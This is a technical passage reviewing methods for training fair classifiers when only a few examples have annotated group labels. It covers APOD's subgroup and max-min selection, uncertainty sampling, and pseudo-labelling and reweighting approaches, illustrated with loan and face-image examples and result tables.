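The guesses are least reliable in the first rounds, when the attribute predictor has fewer than ten labels (the cold-start problem). If a group makes up 5% of the pool, ten random examples will include none of its members 60% of the time. The predictor would then assign everyone to the other group, leaving two of the four guessed subgroups empty and their accuracies undefined.

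Wang and colleagues describe the starting set as a random sample in their account of the algorithm, but in their experimental details they say that the starting examples were "randomly selected from each group". A developer can do this only after learning some people's groups, which uses up annotations. Finding the first member of a group that makes up 5% of the data takes 20 random annotations on average. Finding both sexes in CelebA takes few, since more than 99% of random sets of ten would include both.

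The starting set needs more annotations if it has to cover every subgroup. Hedman and colleagues begin each run with four labelled examples, one for each combination of outcome and group. On CelebA, finding the first blond man would take about 117 annotations if images were drawn at random from the whole set, or about 17 if they were drawn only from the blond images.

How much a predictor can learn from so few labels depends on how clearly the embedding separates the groups. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) used perceived-gender labels only to find a dividing plane in the latent space of an image generator. The resulting classifiers had an equal opportunity difference of 11.1 with ten labelled images and 9.6 with all 162,000, an improvement within the error bars. Nam and colleagues got a similar result on bird photographs in which the group is the background,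 land or water. With an attribute predictor trained on 58 labelled images, six of them from the rarest subgroup, the final classifier's worst-group accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.0% for ten times as many labels.

Both attributes are easy to see in a picture. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) inferred groups by clustering raw images and taking a majority vote among the known labels in each cluster. This worked fairly well for coloured digits but less well on two more complex image datasets. Inferring ethnicity from a bank's account records may be even harder, so the bank should annotate more than ten examples in its initial stratified random sample.

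### More than two groups

Combining attributes multiplies the number of subgroups. Two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands make 24 groups, or 48 subgroups with a binary outcome. A budget of 300 annotations then allows about six per subgroup, and a starting set of ten examples can't cover half of the 24 groups. Wrong guesses about sensitive attributes also seem to do more harm when there are more groups. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* reports that when a classifier was trained on an attribute predictor's guesses, the predictor's errors severely affected fairness, especially on a face dataset with four ethnic groups.

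Wang and colleagues define their rule for two groups. With three, subtracting the mean accuracy would give less priority to an outcome class in which two groups are behind than to one in which only one is, even if the largest gap is the same. For example, accuracies of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60 give a lowest centred value of −0.20, while 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60 give −0.10, although the largest gap is 0.30 in both cases. Subtracting the best group's accuracy instead of the mean would avoid this.

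When subgroups are small, the lowest measured accuracy is also more likely to be due to chance. Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate on all 48 subgroups and the pool contains ten examples of each. Even if every guess about group membership is correct, there is an 80% chance that at least one subgroup will have a measured accuracy of 50% or less. The rule would then send annotations to a subgroup with no real disadvantage.

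Merging groups reduces the number of subgroups but hides differences between the merged groups. Nam and colleagues used a dataset of online comments labeled with eight overlapping identities, such as Muslim, Christian and Black, but trained with a single attribute that recorded whether a comment mentioned any of them. A selection rule based on that attribute would compare only four subgroups, but it could not detect whether a classifier makes more mistakes on comments about Muslims than on comments about Christians.

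## Choosing the individual example

After APOD chooses a subgroup, it picks one example from it to annotate. It uses a max-min rule, which selects the candidate whose nearest annotated example is farthest away. The idea is that an example unlike any already annotated should add the most new information.

### The max-min rule

Let $h_i$ be the embedding of example $i$, $S$ the annotated set and $U$ the unannotated members of the chosen guessed subgroup. Wang and colleagues select

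$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \in U} \; \min_{j \in S} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert.$$

The inner minimum is the distance from a candidate to its nearest annotated example. The outer maximum picks the candidate for whom this distance is largest. The rule aims to shrink the coverage radius, which is the largest distance from any example in the dataset $D$ to its nearest annotated example:

$$\delta = \max_{i \in D} \; \min_{j \in S} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert.$$

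The embeddings in their experiments have 32 to 256 dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. In the invented example below, the lender has annotated borrowers 1 and 2, and the chosen subgroup is men who repaid.

| Borrower | Subgroup | Position | Distance to 1 | Distance to 2 | Distance to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man who repaid (annotated) | (0, 0) | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Woman who repaid (annotated) | (6, 0) | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
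| 3 | Guessed man who repaid | (3, −4) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Guessed man who repaid | (6, 2) | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Guessed woman who defaulted | (12, 8) | 14.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The coverage radius is 10 because of borrower 5. The rule can choose only between borrowers 3 and 4, and it selects borrower 3. The largest distance within the chosen subgroup then falls from 5 to 2, but the radius for the whole dataset stays at 10. Without the restriction to one subgroup, the rule would have selected borrower 5 and cut the radius to 5.

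The candidates must come from the chosen subgroup, but the rule measures their distances to all annotated examples, so borrower 4 counts as well covered because an annotated woman is nearby. If the rule measured distances only to annotated men who repaid, borrower 4 would be 6.3 away and the rule would choose him instead. Measuring distances only within the subgroup may suit the fairness penalty better, since the penalty compares the classifier's results for men and women, and an annotated woman provides no information about its results for men.

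### Core-set selection

The rule comes from *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sener and Savarese, 2017), which used it to choose which images to label with outcomes. The aim was to find a core-set, a small labelled set from which a model can learn nearly as much as from the whole pool. The paper's basic algorithm repeatedly adds the point farthest from the labelled set. The resulting coverage radius is at most twice the smallest possible with the same number of labels. APOD loses this guarantee for the pool as a whole because it considers only one subgroup at a time.

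Sener and Savarese justify the rule with a bound. If the model has zero loss on the labelled examples, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ its average loss on the $N$ examples of the pool is at most

$$\delta\,(\lambda_\ell + \lambda_\eta L K) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \log(1/\gamma)}{2N}},$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $K$ the number of classes. The constants $\lambda_\ell$ and $\lambda_\eta$ limit how quickly the loss and the class probabilities can change with distance. An example close to a labelled one therefore can't have a much larger loss. In the central case, the labels for sale are group labels, so the bound applies most directly to the attribute predictor and not to the classifier whose bias the developer wants to reduce.

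A smaller radius does not reliably produce a better model. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) tested the argument with 28 to 148 labels, about the size of a small annotation budget. On a pool of 2,000 handwritten digits, the original bound would fall below the largest possible loss only once the entire pool was labelled. Even with a tighter bound, the farthest-point algorithm would have needed labels for at least about 88% of the pool.

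The algorithm achieved the smallest radius, as intended, but it was less accurate than random choice on these digits whenever the distances came from a representation learned without labels. It did better than random choice when Equilbey retrained a network after each batch. APOD keeps its embedding fixed, so the result for representations learned without labels may be more relevant to it.

### Outliers and wrong outcome labels

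The farthest candidate is often isolated. Suppose that borrower 5 is a guessed man who repaid, whose income was entered with an extra zero, and that 50 candidates have the same position as borrower 3. The max-min rule would choose borrower 5 because he is 10 away from the nearest annotated example. Annotating him would lower the 52 candidates' average distance to the nearest annotated example only from 5.0 to 4.8, while annotating one of the 50 would lower it to 0.2.

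The k-medoids method minimises the average distance instead of the largest. On both of Equilbey's image pools, a greedy version was more accurate than random choice under every distance tested. It made little difference on artificial data with two overlapping classes. Groups may overlap similarly in a bank's embeddings, for example if account records reveal little about ethnicity.

Sener and Savarese addressed the problem with outliers by proposing a robust version of their method, which can leave up to one in 10,000 examples uncovered (three in a pool of 30,000). A developer using APOD could similarly skip the few most distant candidates, or check their records before paying to annotate them.

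The max-min rule can also select examples with wrong outcome labels. If a man defaulted but is labeled as having repaid, his embedding may lie among the defaulters, far from the annotated repayers. An annotator would correctly record his sex, but the outcome label would still be wrong. The fairness penalty would count the classifier's correct refusal as a mistake. With ten annotated men in the "repaid" category, this one record would lower their measured true positive rate by ten percentage points.

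Annotating too many unusual examples can distort the measured gap, even if their labels are correct. Suppose a classifier approves 90% of typical men who repaid but only 40% of unusual ones, who make up a tenth of the subgroup. The true positive rate for men who repaid is 0.85, but the estimate is 0.65 if half the annotated men are unusual. One possible correction is to weight each annotated man by the number of men in the guessed subgroup who are closer to him than to any other annotated man. Equilbey's analysis uses weights of this kind for the loss.

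### Entropy and disagreement

Uncertainty sampling uses a model's predictions instead of distances. It can mean several things when the developer is buying group labels. The table shows three possible signals, in bits, for three invented candidates.

| Candidate | Repayment probability, final model | Repayment probability, early model | Probability of being a man | Entropy of outcome prediction | Entropy of attribute predictor | Disagreement |
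|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Choosing the borrower whose outcome prediction has the highest entropy would select candidate A. This entropy measures uncertainty about whether the borrower repaid, which the lender already knows. Borrowers like A could still be useful because they are close to the approval cut-off, where a fairness penalty can most easily change the decision. Wang and colleagues tested this rule against APOD, applying it to the whole pool without first choosing a subgroup.

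The entropy of the attribute predictor's output measures uncertainty about the group label itself, and would select B. This is the more natural form of uncertainty sampling for group annotation, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. It is less suitable when the developer is trying to find men, because B has only a 50% chance of being a man, compared with 95% for A, if the probabilities are accurate. The examples whose labels would most improve the predictor may thus be poor choices for finding members of the targeted subgroup. Entropy sampling may also keep selecting people from a region where men and women have similar embeddings and more labels would not help to separate them.

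Both kinds of entropy depend on the quality of the predicted probabilities. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, note that neural networks estimate uncertainty poorly when they have few labels. In the central case, this mainly affects the attribute predictor in the first rounds.

Disagreement measures how much two models' predictions differ. The table uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

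$$\text{KL} = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the final model gives to outcome $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability from a copy saved earlier in training. Candidate A has a disagreement of zero even though both models are completely unsure about the outcome. Candidate C has the highest disagreement because the prediction changed during training.

These changes may reveal people who do not fit the majority pattern, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first. LaBonte and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, disagreement is higher for a minority example than for a majority example with equally strong features.

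### Selective last-layer finetuning

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues used disagreement in a method called selective last-layer finetuning (SELF). SELF buys outcome labels, not group labels. It works as follows:

1. Train a network normally and save an early copy.
2. Compare the two models' predictions on held-out examples.
3. Buy outcome labels for the examples with the largest disagreement.
4. Adjust the network's last layer on these examples, giving each outcome class equal weight.

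The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The benchmarks are CelebA, Waterbirds (bird photographs), CivilComments (online comments that may be toxic) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences that may contradict each other). The method in the last row retrains the last layer on held-out examples with known group labels, balanced across subgroups.

| How the method chooses examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
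|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with an early copy | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| Random choice | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Largest loss | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
| Balanced by known group labels | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Choosing examples by disagreement came within about three points of the method with group labels on every benchmark. But it beat random choice on only three benchmarks, by 1.9 to 5.7 points, and did slightly worse on CivilComments. On CelebA, the difference of 3.7 points was smaller than the standard deviation of the random results, which was 6.4 points.

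SELF can work with as few as 20 outcome labels, but the researchers used validation data to choose among 20, 100 and 500, so the table does not show what 20 labels would achieve on every benchmark. The validation data also had group labels, which covered about 9,900 images for CelebA. In a separate test, SELF still performed well with only 1% of these group labels.

Selecting the examples with the largest loss may be the most useful rule in the table for a developer buying group labels. It requires the outcome of every candidate, which the developer has in the central case. On CelebA, about 25% of the images it selected showed blond men, compared with 1% of the held-out images and 2% of those selected by disagreement. A random draw from the blond images would contain about 6% men. Ranking held-out examples by loss could therefore help find a rare subgroup before any attribute predictor exists.

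On CivilComments, the rule raised the share of examples from the worst subgroup from 7% to 51%, but worst-group accuracy was more than 16 points lower than with disagreement. After finetuning, the network classified only 0.4% of the selected comments correctly. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that selecting by largest loss finds the most difficult or noisiest examples, while selecting by disagreement finds the most uncertain ones.

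### Difficult or typical examples

Dharmasiri and colleagues (July 2025) also compared difficult and typical examples without using group labels to select them. They ranked the training examples in each of the ten datasets by each of five scores. From each ranking, they selected the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring, those near the median, or a spread across the range, and compared the results with those from random selection. They balanced every selection by outcome class as far as the data allowed, and trained a new model on only the selected examples.

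The next table covers selections based on two of the scores and counts the datasets on which each selection gave higher, equal or lower worst-group accuracy than random choice. The error score measures how far a trained model's predicted probabilities are from the true outcome. The distance score measures how far an example's embedding is from the nearest cluster centre, so its highest values identify unusual examples, much as the max-min rule does.

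| Selected examples | Keeping 40% of the data | Keeping 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 6 higher, 1 equal, 3 lower | 2 higher, 1 equal, 7 lower |
| Smallest error | 1 higher, 9 lower | 3 higher, 1 equal, 6 lower |
| Farthest from a centre | 2 higher, 1 equal, 7 lower | 2 higher, 8 lower |
| Closest to a centre | 2 higher, 8 lower | 2 higher, 1 equal, 7 lower |
| Median distance | 5 higher, 5 lower | 5 higher, 1 equal, 4 lower |

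Choosing difficult examples helped only when the selection was large. On Waterbirds, keeping the 40% of examples with the largest errors gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 58.2% for random choice. With 5% of the data, or about 240 images, random choice did better, at 44.7% compared with 31.9%. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that difficulty scores are often high for mislabelled examples and for examples too unusual to teach the model much. Leaving out the most difficult 3% improved the results of some very small selections.

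Choosing the easiest examples, the 5% of Waterbirds images with the smallest errors, gave an average accuracy of 94.8%, almost the same as random choice, but a worst-group accuracy of only 24.8%. Easy examples usually follow the majority pattern, such as water birds photographed on water, so the model trains on few exceptions.

The choice of subgroup mattered much more than either preference. Choosing the same number of Waterbirds images at random, but balancing them across the four subgroups as far as possible, reached 89.0%. On a set of car photographs, by contrast, selecting 10% of the data by embedding distance left the association between outcome and group almost exactly as strong as in a random sample, whether the selected photographs were typical or unusual. These results support choosing a subgroup before considering distances, as APOD does.

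These experiments trained only on the examples they selected, whereas a classifier in the central case still learns from every outcome label. A poor choice of people to annotate should therefore hurt the classifier's accuracy less, but it can still mean that the fairness penalty is computed from an unrepresentative sample of a subgroup.

Hacohen and colleagues offer a reason why small budgets favour typical examples. In their simplest model, 80% of the data is easy to learn and 20% is hard. With $m_1$ easy and $m_2$ hard examples, the error is

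$$0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1 m_2}.$$

Starting from a proportional sample of $m$ examples, adding an easy example reduces the error at a rate of $0.8\,e^{-0.8m}$, and adding a hard one reduces it at a rate of $0.02\,e^{-0.02m}$. The two rates are equal at $m = \ln(40)/0.78 \approx 4.7$. Below that, it is better to add easy examples, and above it, hard ones. The threshold in a real problem could be very different. The researchers also built a method that divides the pool into clusters and labels the most typical image in each. On a ten-class image dataset, a model that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy with ten labelled images chosen this way, 39.4 percentage points more than with ten chosen at random.

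Their model minimises the average error, which gives little weight to a small group. Preferring typical examples across the whole pool could therefore neglect the people whom the classifier treats worst. The preference makes more sense within a guessed subgroup, where the developer could annotate typical members first and less typical ones later. The only direct evidence on group labels weighs against starting with typical members. In Wang and colleagues' test on medical survey data, the max-min rule beat random choice within the subgroup, but the test did not include a rule that favours typical members.

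## Training a model on partly annotated data

A small annotation budget leaves thousands of examples without a group label. APOD uses only the outcome labels of these examples to train the classifier. Other training methods also predict their groups, which makes much more data available for reducing bias but introduces errors.

### The APOD loss

Wang and colleagues retrain the classifier's head after every annotation. They want to minimise

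$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h_i, y_i) + \lambda\left[(\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1)^2 + (\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1)^2\right].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss averaged over all $N$ training examples. It measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true outcomes. The second term penalizes unequal error rates among the annotated examples only, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ up to 2 and found that 0.5 gave a good balance on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, and that 0.1 did so on a loan default dataset.

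Gradient descent can't minimise this loss directly. It adjusts each weight by calculating how a tiny change in that weight would change the loss. Suppose the lender has annotated ten women who repaid, and the classifier approves six of them. A tiny change in the weights alters their scores slightly, but the classifier still approves six, so the true positive rate stays at 0.60 and its derivative is zero. If one woman's score crosses the cut-off, the rate jumps to 0.50 or 0.70, where it has no derivative. Gradient descent therefore can't use the penalty to work out how to change the weights.

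APOD replaces each decision with a margin $m_i$, which is the head's score for approval minus its score for refusal. The classifier approves people with positive margins. The loss becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left(\bar{m}_{0,y} - \bar{m}_{1,y}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{m}_{a,y}$ is the average margin of the annotated examples with group $a$ and outcome $y$. Margins change smoothly with the weights, so this version has a usable gradient.

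However, equal average margins do not guarantee equal rates. Suppose the lender has annotated two women who repaid, with margins of −1 and 5, and two men who repaid, both with margins of 2. The classifier approves one of the women and both men. The table compares the true rates with three smooth substitutes.

| Quantity compared | Women (−1 and 5) | Men (2 and 2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
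| Average margin | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Average sigmoid of the margin | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average cross-entropy loss | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

APOD's penalty is zero here, although the classifier refuses half of the women. The penalty can also be positive when the classifier approves both groups at the same rate. If the women's margins were both 1 and the men's were both 5, the classifier would approve all four people, but the penalty would be $16\lambda$.

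Wang and colleagues mention the sigmoid function but chose the straight line for simplicity. The sigmoid compresses every margin into a number between 0 and 1, so a very large margin can't offset a refusal in the average as easily. *Fair Machine Learning Under Limited Demographically Labeled Data* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Iyer, 2021) compares the groups' average losses instead. This also detects the disparity in the example, but one confidently wrong prediction can dominate the average.

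The penalty can be very sensitive to individual people when a subgroup has few annotated members. With three annotated men and 42 annotated women, each man affects his group's average 14 times as much as each woman affects hers. Suppose the training set has 30,000 examples, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the average margins differ by 2. For each of the three men's margins, the gradient of the penalty is then at least 20,000 times as large as that of the classification loss. A flexible head could reduce the penalty by changing its predictions only for those three men and a few similar ones.

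### Retraining only the head

Retraining a whole neural network after every annotation would be slow, so Wang and colleagues freeze the body and train only the head, for ten passes through the data each time. In the task of recognising wavy hair in photos, the head has roughly 20,000 weights and the body about 11 million. Freezing the body also keeps the embeddings fixed, so the distances in the max-min rule do not change between rounds.

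The disadvantage is that the head can't recover information that the body has discarded. Suppose the body gives women who repaid and women who defaulted the same embeddings. Any head would then approve the same share of both, so women's true and false positive rates would be equal. To satisfy equalized odds, the classifier would also have to approve the same share of repaying and defaulting men, which would make it useless for both groups.

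The problem is less serious if the embedding contains the necessary information but the original head relies too much on features associated with one group, because retraining the head can correct that. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues more than doubled worst-group accuracy just by balancing the images used to retrain the last layer, so the frozen layers must have retained a lot of information about blond men's hair. This may not hold for a bank's records or a different network.

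How the developer trains the body may affect which problem occurs. Wang and colleagues' main text describes training it to predict outcomes, but their implementation details describe a contrastive loss, which needs no labels. A body trained on outcomes may learn a shortcut that works for the majority and discard features that matter for a small group. A body trained with a contrastive loss does not learn this shortcut from the outcome labels, but its embedding may be less useful for predicting the outcome.

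A developer can check for lost information by retraining the head, without a penalty, on annotated examples balanced across subgroups. If the retrained head still does badly on other annotated members of one subgroup, the body may need retraining, although a very small sample could also explain the failure.

### How training and selection affect each other

The max-min rule selects people who are unlike those already annotated, but the penalty treats the annotated people as representative. This mismatch can reverse the apparent direction of the bias.

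As in the earlier example of unusual borrowers, suppose the classifier approves 90% of typical men who repaid and 40% of unusual ones. For women, the figures are 80% and 30%. A tenth of each group is unusual.

| People included | Men's true positive rate | Women's true positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who repaid | 0.85 | 0.75 | Men 0.10 higher |
| Half of the annotated men unusual, women representative | 0.65 | 0.75 | Women 0.10 higher |
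| Half of the annotated men and women unusual | 0.65 | 0.55 | Men 0.10 higher |

In the second case, a penalty on the true rates would push the classifier to approve more men and fewer women, widening the real gap. The third case gives the right gap even though both rates are wrong, because the errors are the same size. Choosing unusual examples unevenly across groups can therefore do more harm than choosing many from both. APOD is likely to choose unevenly because it repeatedly selects from whichever subgroup is furthest behind.

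The retrained head then influences the next selection. The group selection step measures accuracy on the whole pool, using guessed group labels, rather than on the annotated sample. If the guesses are good, the measurement will show that women have fallen further behind, and the step will select women next. Some of them will be unusual, which moves the annotated sample towards the third case. The loop can thus correct the mistake if the budget lasts long enough.

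If the guesses are poor, the loop may not correct the mistake. The attribute predictor is trained on the same skewed sample used to calculate the penalty, and its errors can shrink or reverse the gap measured in the pool. Wang and colleagues did not test this feedback separately. A developer could reduce the distortion by reweighting the annotated examples or by calculating the penalty only on those drawn at random.

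### Guessing the missing group labels

Instead of ignoring the missing group labels, a developer can fill them in with an attribute predictor. These guesses are known as pseudo-labels. The confidence threshold mentioned earlier is part of confidence-based group label assignment (CGL), the method in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*. The full procedure is:

1. Train an attribute predictor on 80% of the annotated examples.
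2. Use the other 20% to find the confidence threshold that best separates correct guesses from wrong ones.
3. Keep every guess above the threshold.
4. Give everyone else a random group label, drawn in the proportions found for their outcome class.
5. Train the classifier with an existing fairness method, as if all the group labels were real.

The researchers compared CGL with three simpler ways of handling images without group labels. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, the classifier predicted one of three age bands, and the groups were four ethnicities. On CelebA, it predicted blond hair. They used three fairness methods: FairHSIC makes embeddings less dependent on the group, LBC reweights the training examples, and MFD makes embeddings more similar across groups. The table shows the largest accuracy gap between any two groups with the same outcome, in percentage points.

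| Treatment of images without a group label | UTKFace, FairHSIC, 10% labelled | UTKFace, LBC, 10% labelled | UTKFace, MFD, 10% labelled | CelebA, MFD, 1% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the image | 42.0 | 42.5 | 36.0 | 15.6 |
| Give it a random group label | 36.5 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 31.7 |
| Always use the predictor's guess | 33.5 | 36.5 | 35.8 | 11.4 |
| Use CGL | 32.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 | 10.8 |

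On UTKFace, two of the three fairness methods had a larger gap than ordinary training (39.0 points) when they used only the images with group labels, probably because discarding the other images also discarded 90% of the age labels. Accuracy fell to 71.2% with LBC, compared with about 80% for the other three treatments. A developer in the central case can avoid this problem by keeping every example in the classification loss, as APOD does.

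The random-label results seem less favourable to APOD, but they do not show how it would compare with pseudo-labels. On CelebA, the gap with random labels was almost three times as large as with pseudo-labels. The researchers describe using random labels as equivalent to applying the fairness penalty only to the images with real group labels, but random labels also weaken the penalty. If a share $s$ of each subgroup has real labels and the rest have random ones, the measured gap is only $s$ times the gap on the labelled images. With 1% labelled, a gap of 0.50 would be measured as 0.005. APOD avoids this problem because it leaves unlabelled examples out of its averages. The CelebA result does show that pseudo-labels can be very useful.

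CGL's advantage over using every guess was largest when the attribute was hard to guess. With 10% of the UTKFace labels, the attribute predictor was right 77.7% of the time. The researchers also tested an artificial predictor with the same accuracy, which they made by replacing every wrong guess with a random label. CGL did about as well as this predictor and better than using every guess. This suggests that systematic mistakes, such as repeatedly assigning one kind of face to the wrong group, do more harm than the same number of random ones.

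A smaller gap sometimes came with lower accuracy. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, discarding the unlabelled people gave FairHSIC a gap of 9.4 points, compared with 14.4 for CGL, but an accuracy of only 59.0%, compared with 63.6%.

Additional data without group labels can also help. When the researchers added 73,377 photographs with known ages but guessed ethnicities to UTKFace, the gap for MFD fell from 25.0 to 19.5 points and accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.4%. Ordinary training on the larger dataset gave a gap of 24.0 points, slightly smaller than the gap from fairness training on UTKFace alone with all its group labels.

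These benefits can shrink quickly when the guesses are poor. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, from May 2026, compresses a dataset into a few synthetic images per class, using group labels to give every group equal influence. The researchers hid some of the group labels and filled them in by clustering. The table shows the largest gap between groups, in percentage points, for images of digits and clothing grouped by colour.

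| Group labels known | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.7 | 33.8 |
| 75% | 18.2 | 38.5 |
| 50% | 20.5 | 42.0 |
| 25% | 30.4 | 60.5 |
| 10% | 48.3 | 73.5 |
| 5% | 54.7 | 81.3 |

The method without group labels had a gap of 100 points on both datasets, so even 5% of the labels helped. But cutting the labels to 5% removed nearly half of the benefit on the digits and about 70% on the clothing, and 5% of the digits is still about 3,000 labels, far more than the budgets considered here. Accuracy on the digits fell by less than two points over the same range, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

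### Using only confident guesses

When the attribute predictor is unsure of a person's group, CGL assigns one at random. Kenfack and colleagues propose FairDSR, which instead enforces fairness only on people whose group the predictor can guess with confidence. They argue that a classifier has more opportunity to discriminate against these people because their features reveal their group.

FairDSR's predictor has two versions, a student that learns from the annotated examples and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher makes several predictions for each person, with different parts of the network switched off at random each time. FairDSR averages the predicted probabilities and uses the entropy of the average to measure uncertainty. The student also learns to match the teacher's predictions for people for whom this uncertainty is fairly low, which lets it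 use examples without group labels.

The researchers tuned the uncertainty threshold for each dataset. On Adult it was 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of about 91% for the more likely sex. On a law school dataset, where the predictor guessed sex correctly only 55% of the time, it was 0.66, or a probability of about 63%. A single threshold would therefore not suit every dataset.

The table shows accuracy and the equalized odds gap when 20% of each dataset had group labels.

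| Training | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1% | 0.091 | 68.1% | 0.325 |
| Fairness constraint with real groups | 82.9% | 0.017 | 63.4% | 0.041 |
| Fairness constraint with all guesses | 82.9% | 0.019 | 63.4% | 0.080 |
| Confident guesses only | 83.0% | 0.018 | 67.6% | 0.074 |
| All guesses, weighted by confidence | 84.6% | 0.027 | 67.2% | 0.083 |

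On Adult, where the predictor was right 85% of the time, leaving out uncertain people made almost no difference. On COMPAS, where it was right 72% of the time, leaving them out kept accuracy about four points higher with a similar gap. The weighted version is attractive in the central case because it keeps all the outcome labels, whereas the version with confident guesses trains the classifier on fewer people.

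Kenfack and colleagues also varied the share of the Adult dataset with group labels from 3% to 20%. With fewer labels, accuracy fell slightly but fairness stayed about the same, and FairDSR still balanced the two better than using every guess. The smallest share was about 1,465 people, so the results may not apply to budgets of 100 or 200. The labelled people were also a random sample. If an active method had chosen them, the predictor might have been confident about the wrong people.

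Leaving out people whose predicted group is uncertain could also exclude part of a minority group. Kenfack and colleagues found that underrepresented groups can have higher average uncertainty, although in their data these groups were still represented at stricter uncertainty thresholds. A developer should check this with real group labels, because the predicted labels may not show who was excluded.

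### Bilevel training

Ozdayi and colleagues avoid guessing group labels altogether. Their method, BiFair, gives every training example a weight and adjusts the weights until ordinary training produces a fairer classifier. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the classifier briefly on all the outcome labels, using the current weights.
2. Measure the difference in average loss between groups on the annotated examples.
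3. Calculate how each weight affected that difference, and change the weights to reduce it.

This is bilevel optimisation because one optimisation problem (choosing the weights) contains another (training the classifier). With $D$ as the full training set and $S$ as the annotated set, it can be written as

$$\min_w \; L_{\text{fair}}(\theta^*(w); S) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in D} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

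Solving the inner problem fully after every change in the weights would be expensive, so BiFair approximates it with a few training steps.

BiFair does not rely on predicting a person's group from their other features, which could be important for a bank whose records contain little information about ethnicity. Ozdayi and colleagues report that as the number of real group labels fell, BiFair's performance deteriorated more gradually than that of methods using guessed labels. With group labels for only 0.1% of the training data, their techniques still had less bias than methods that used no group labels.

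BiFair may overfit. With 30,000 training examples and 200 annotations, it would adjust 30,000 weights but measure the result on only 200 people. It could find weights that equalise those 200 people's losses without helping anyone else.

Another version of the method, for datasets with wrong outcome labels, adds the classification loss on the annotated examples to step 2. It assumes that the outcome labels of these examples are correct. This assumption is less safe with the max-min rule, which can favour examples with wrong outcome labels.

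### Retraining the last layer on a balanced set

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is a simpler alternative that needs no attribute predictor or fairness penalty. The developer trains a network normally, then fits a new last layer to a set with equal numbers of examples from each subgroup. DFR is mainly meant to raise worst-group accuracy, but it often also narrows the gaps between groups because the new layer relies less on the majority pattern.

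The rarest subgroup limits the size of the balanced set. Annotating 300 random CelebA images would be expected to find 2.6 blond men, enough for a balanced set of only about ten images. The quota of 150 blond images would raise this to about 34. With the attribute predictor that was correct for 53% of the images it guessed were blond men, annotating 100 such images would allow a balanced set of about 212, but that predictor was trained on about 500 group labels.

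DFR also doesn't use most of the outcome labels when it fits the last layer. APOD uses all of them, which should make its last layer more stable when the budget is small. A compromise would be to keep all examples in the loss and give extra weight to annotated members of rare subgroups.

### Matching the training method to the selection rule

The best examples to annotate depend on how the developer will use the annotations. The pairings below are based on what each training method requires, not on direct comparisons.

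| Training method | What it needs from the annotations | Suitable selection |
|---|---|---|
| APOD's penalty | Representative members of all four subgroups | Guessed subgroups with minimum quotas |
| CGL | An accurate attribute predictor and realistic group proportions | High predictor entropy, plus a stratified random sample |
| Confident guesses only | A predictor that is reliable for many people | Typical examples, plus a stratified random sample |
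| BiFair | A representative sample of each subgroup | Stratified random annotation |
| DFR | Many members of the rarest subgroup | Guessed subgroups or, if outcome labels are reliable, largest loss |

APOD's rule is a partial exception to the first row. Choosing unusual examples within a subgroup beat random choice in Wang and colleagues' test on medical survey data, and this may have been because covering more kinds of people helped more than the distortion in the measured gap hurt.

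Training methods that rely on confident guesses about people's groups conflict with selection rules that seek people whose group is uncertain. Annotating such a person removes the doubt about their group and may improve the predictor's guesses about similar people. But Kenfack and colleagues often got a better balance of accuracy and fairness by leaving out people whose group was uncertain than by using everyone's real group label. With their method, the main benefit of annotating these people would therefore be a better predictor.

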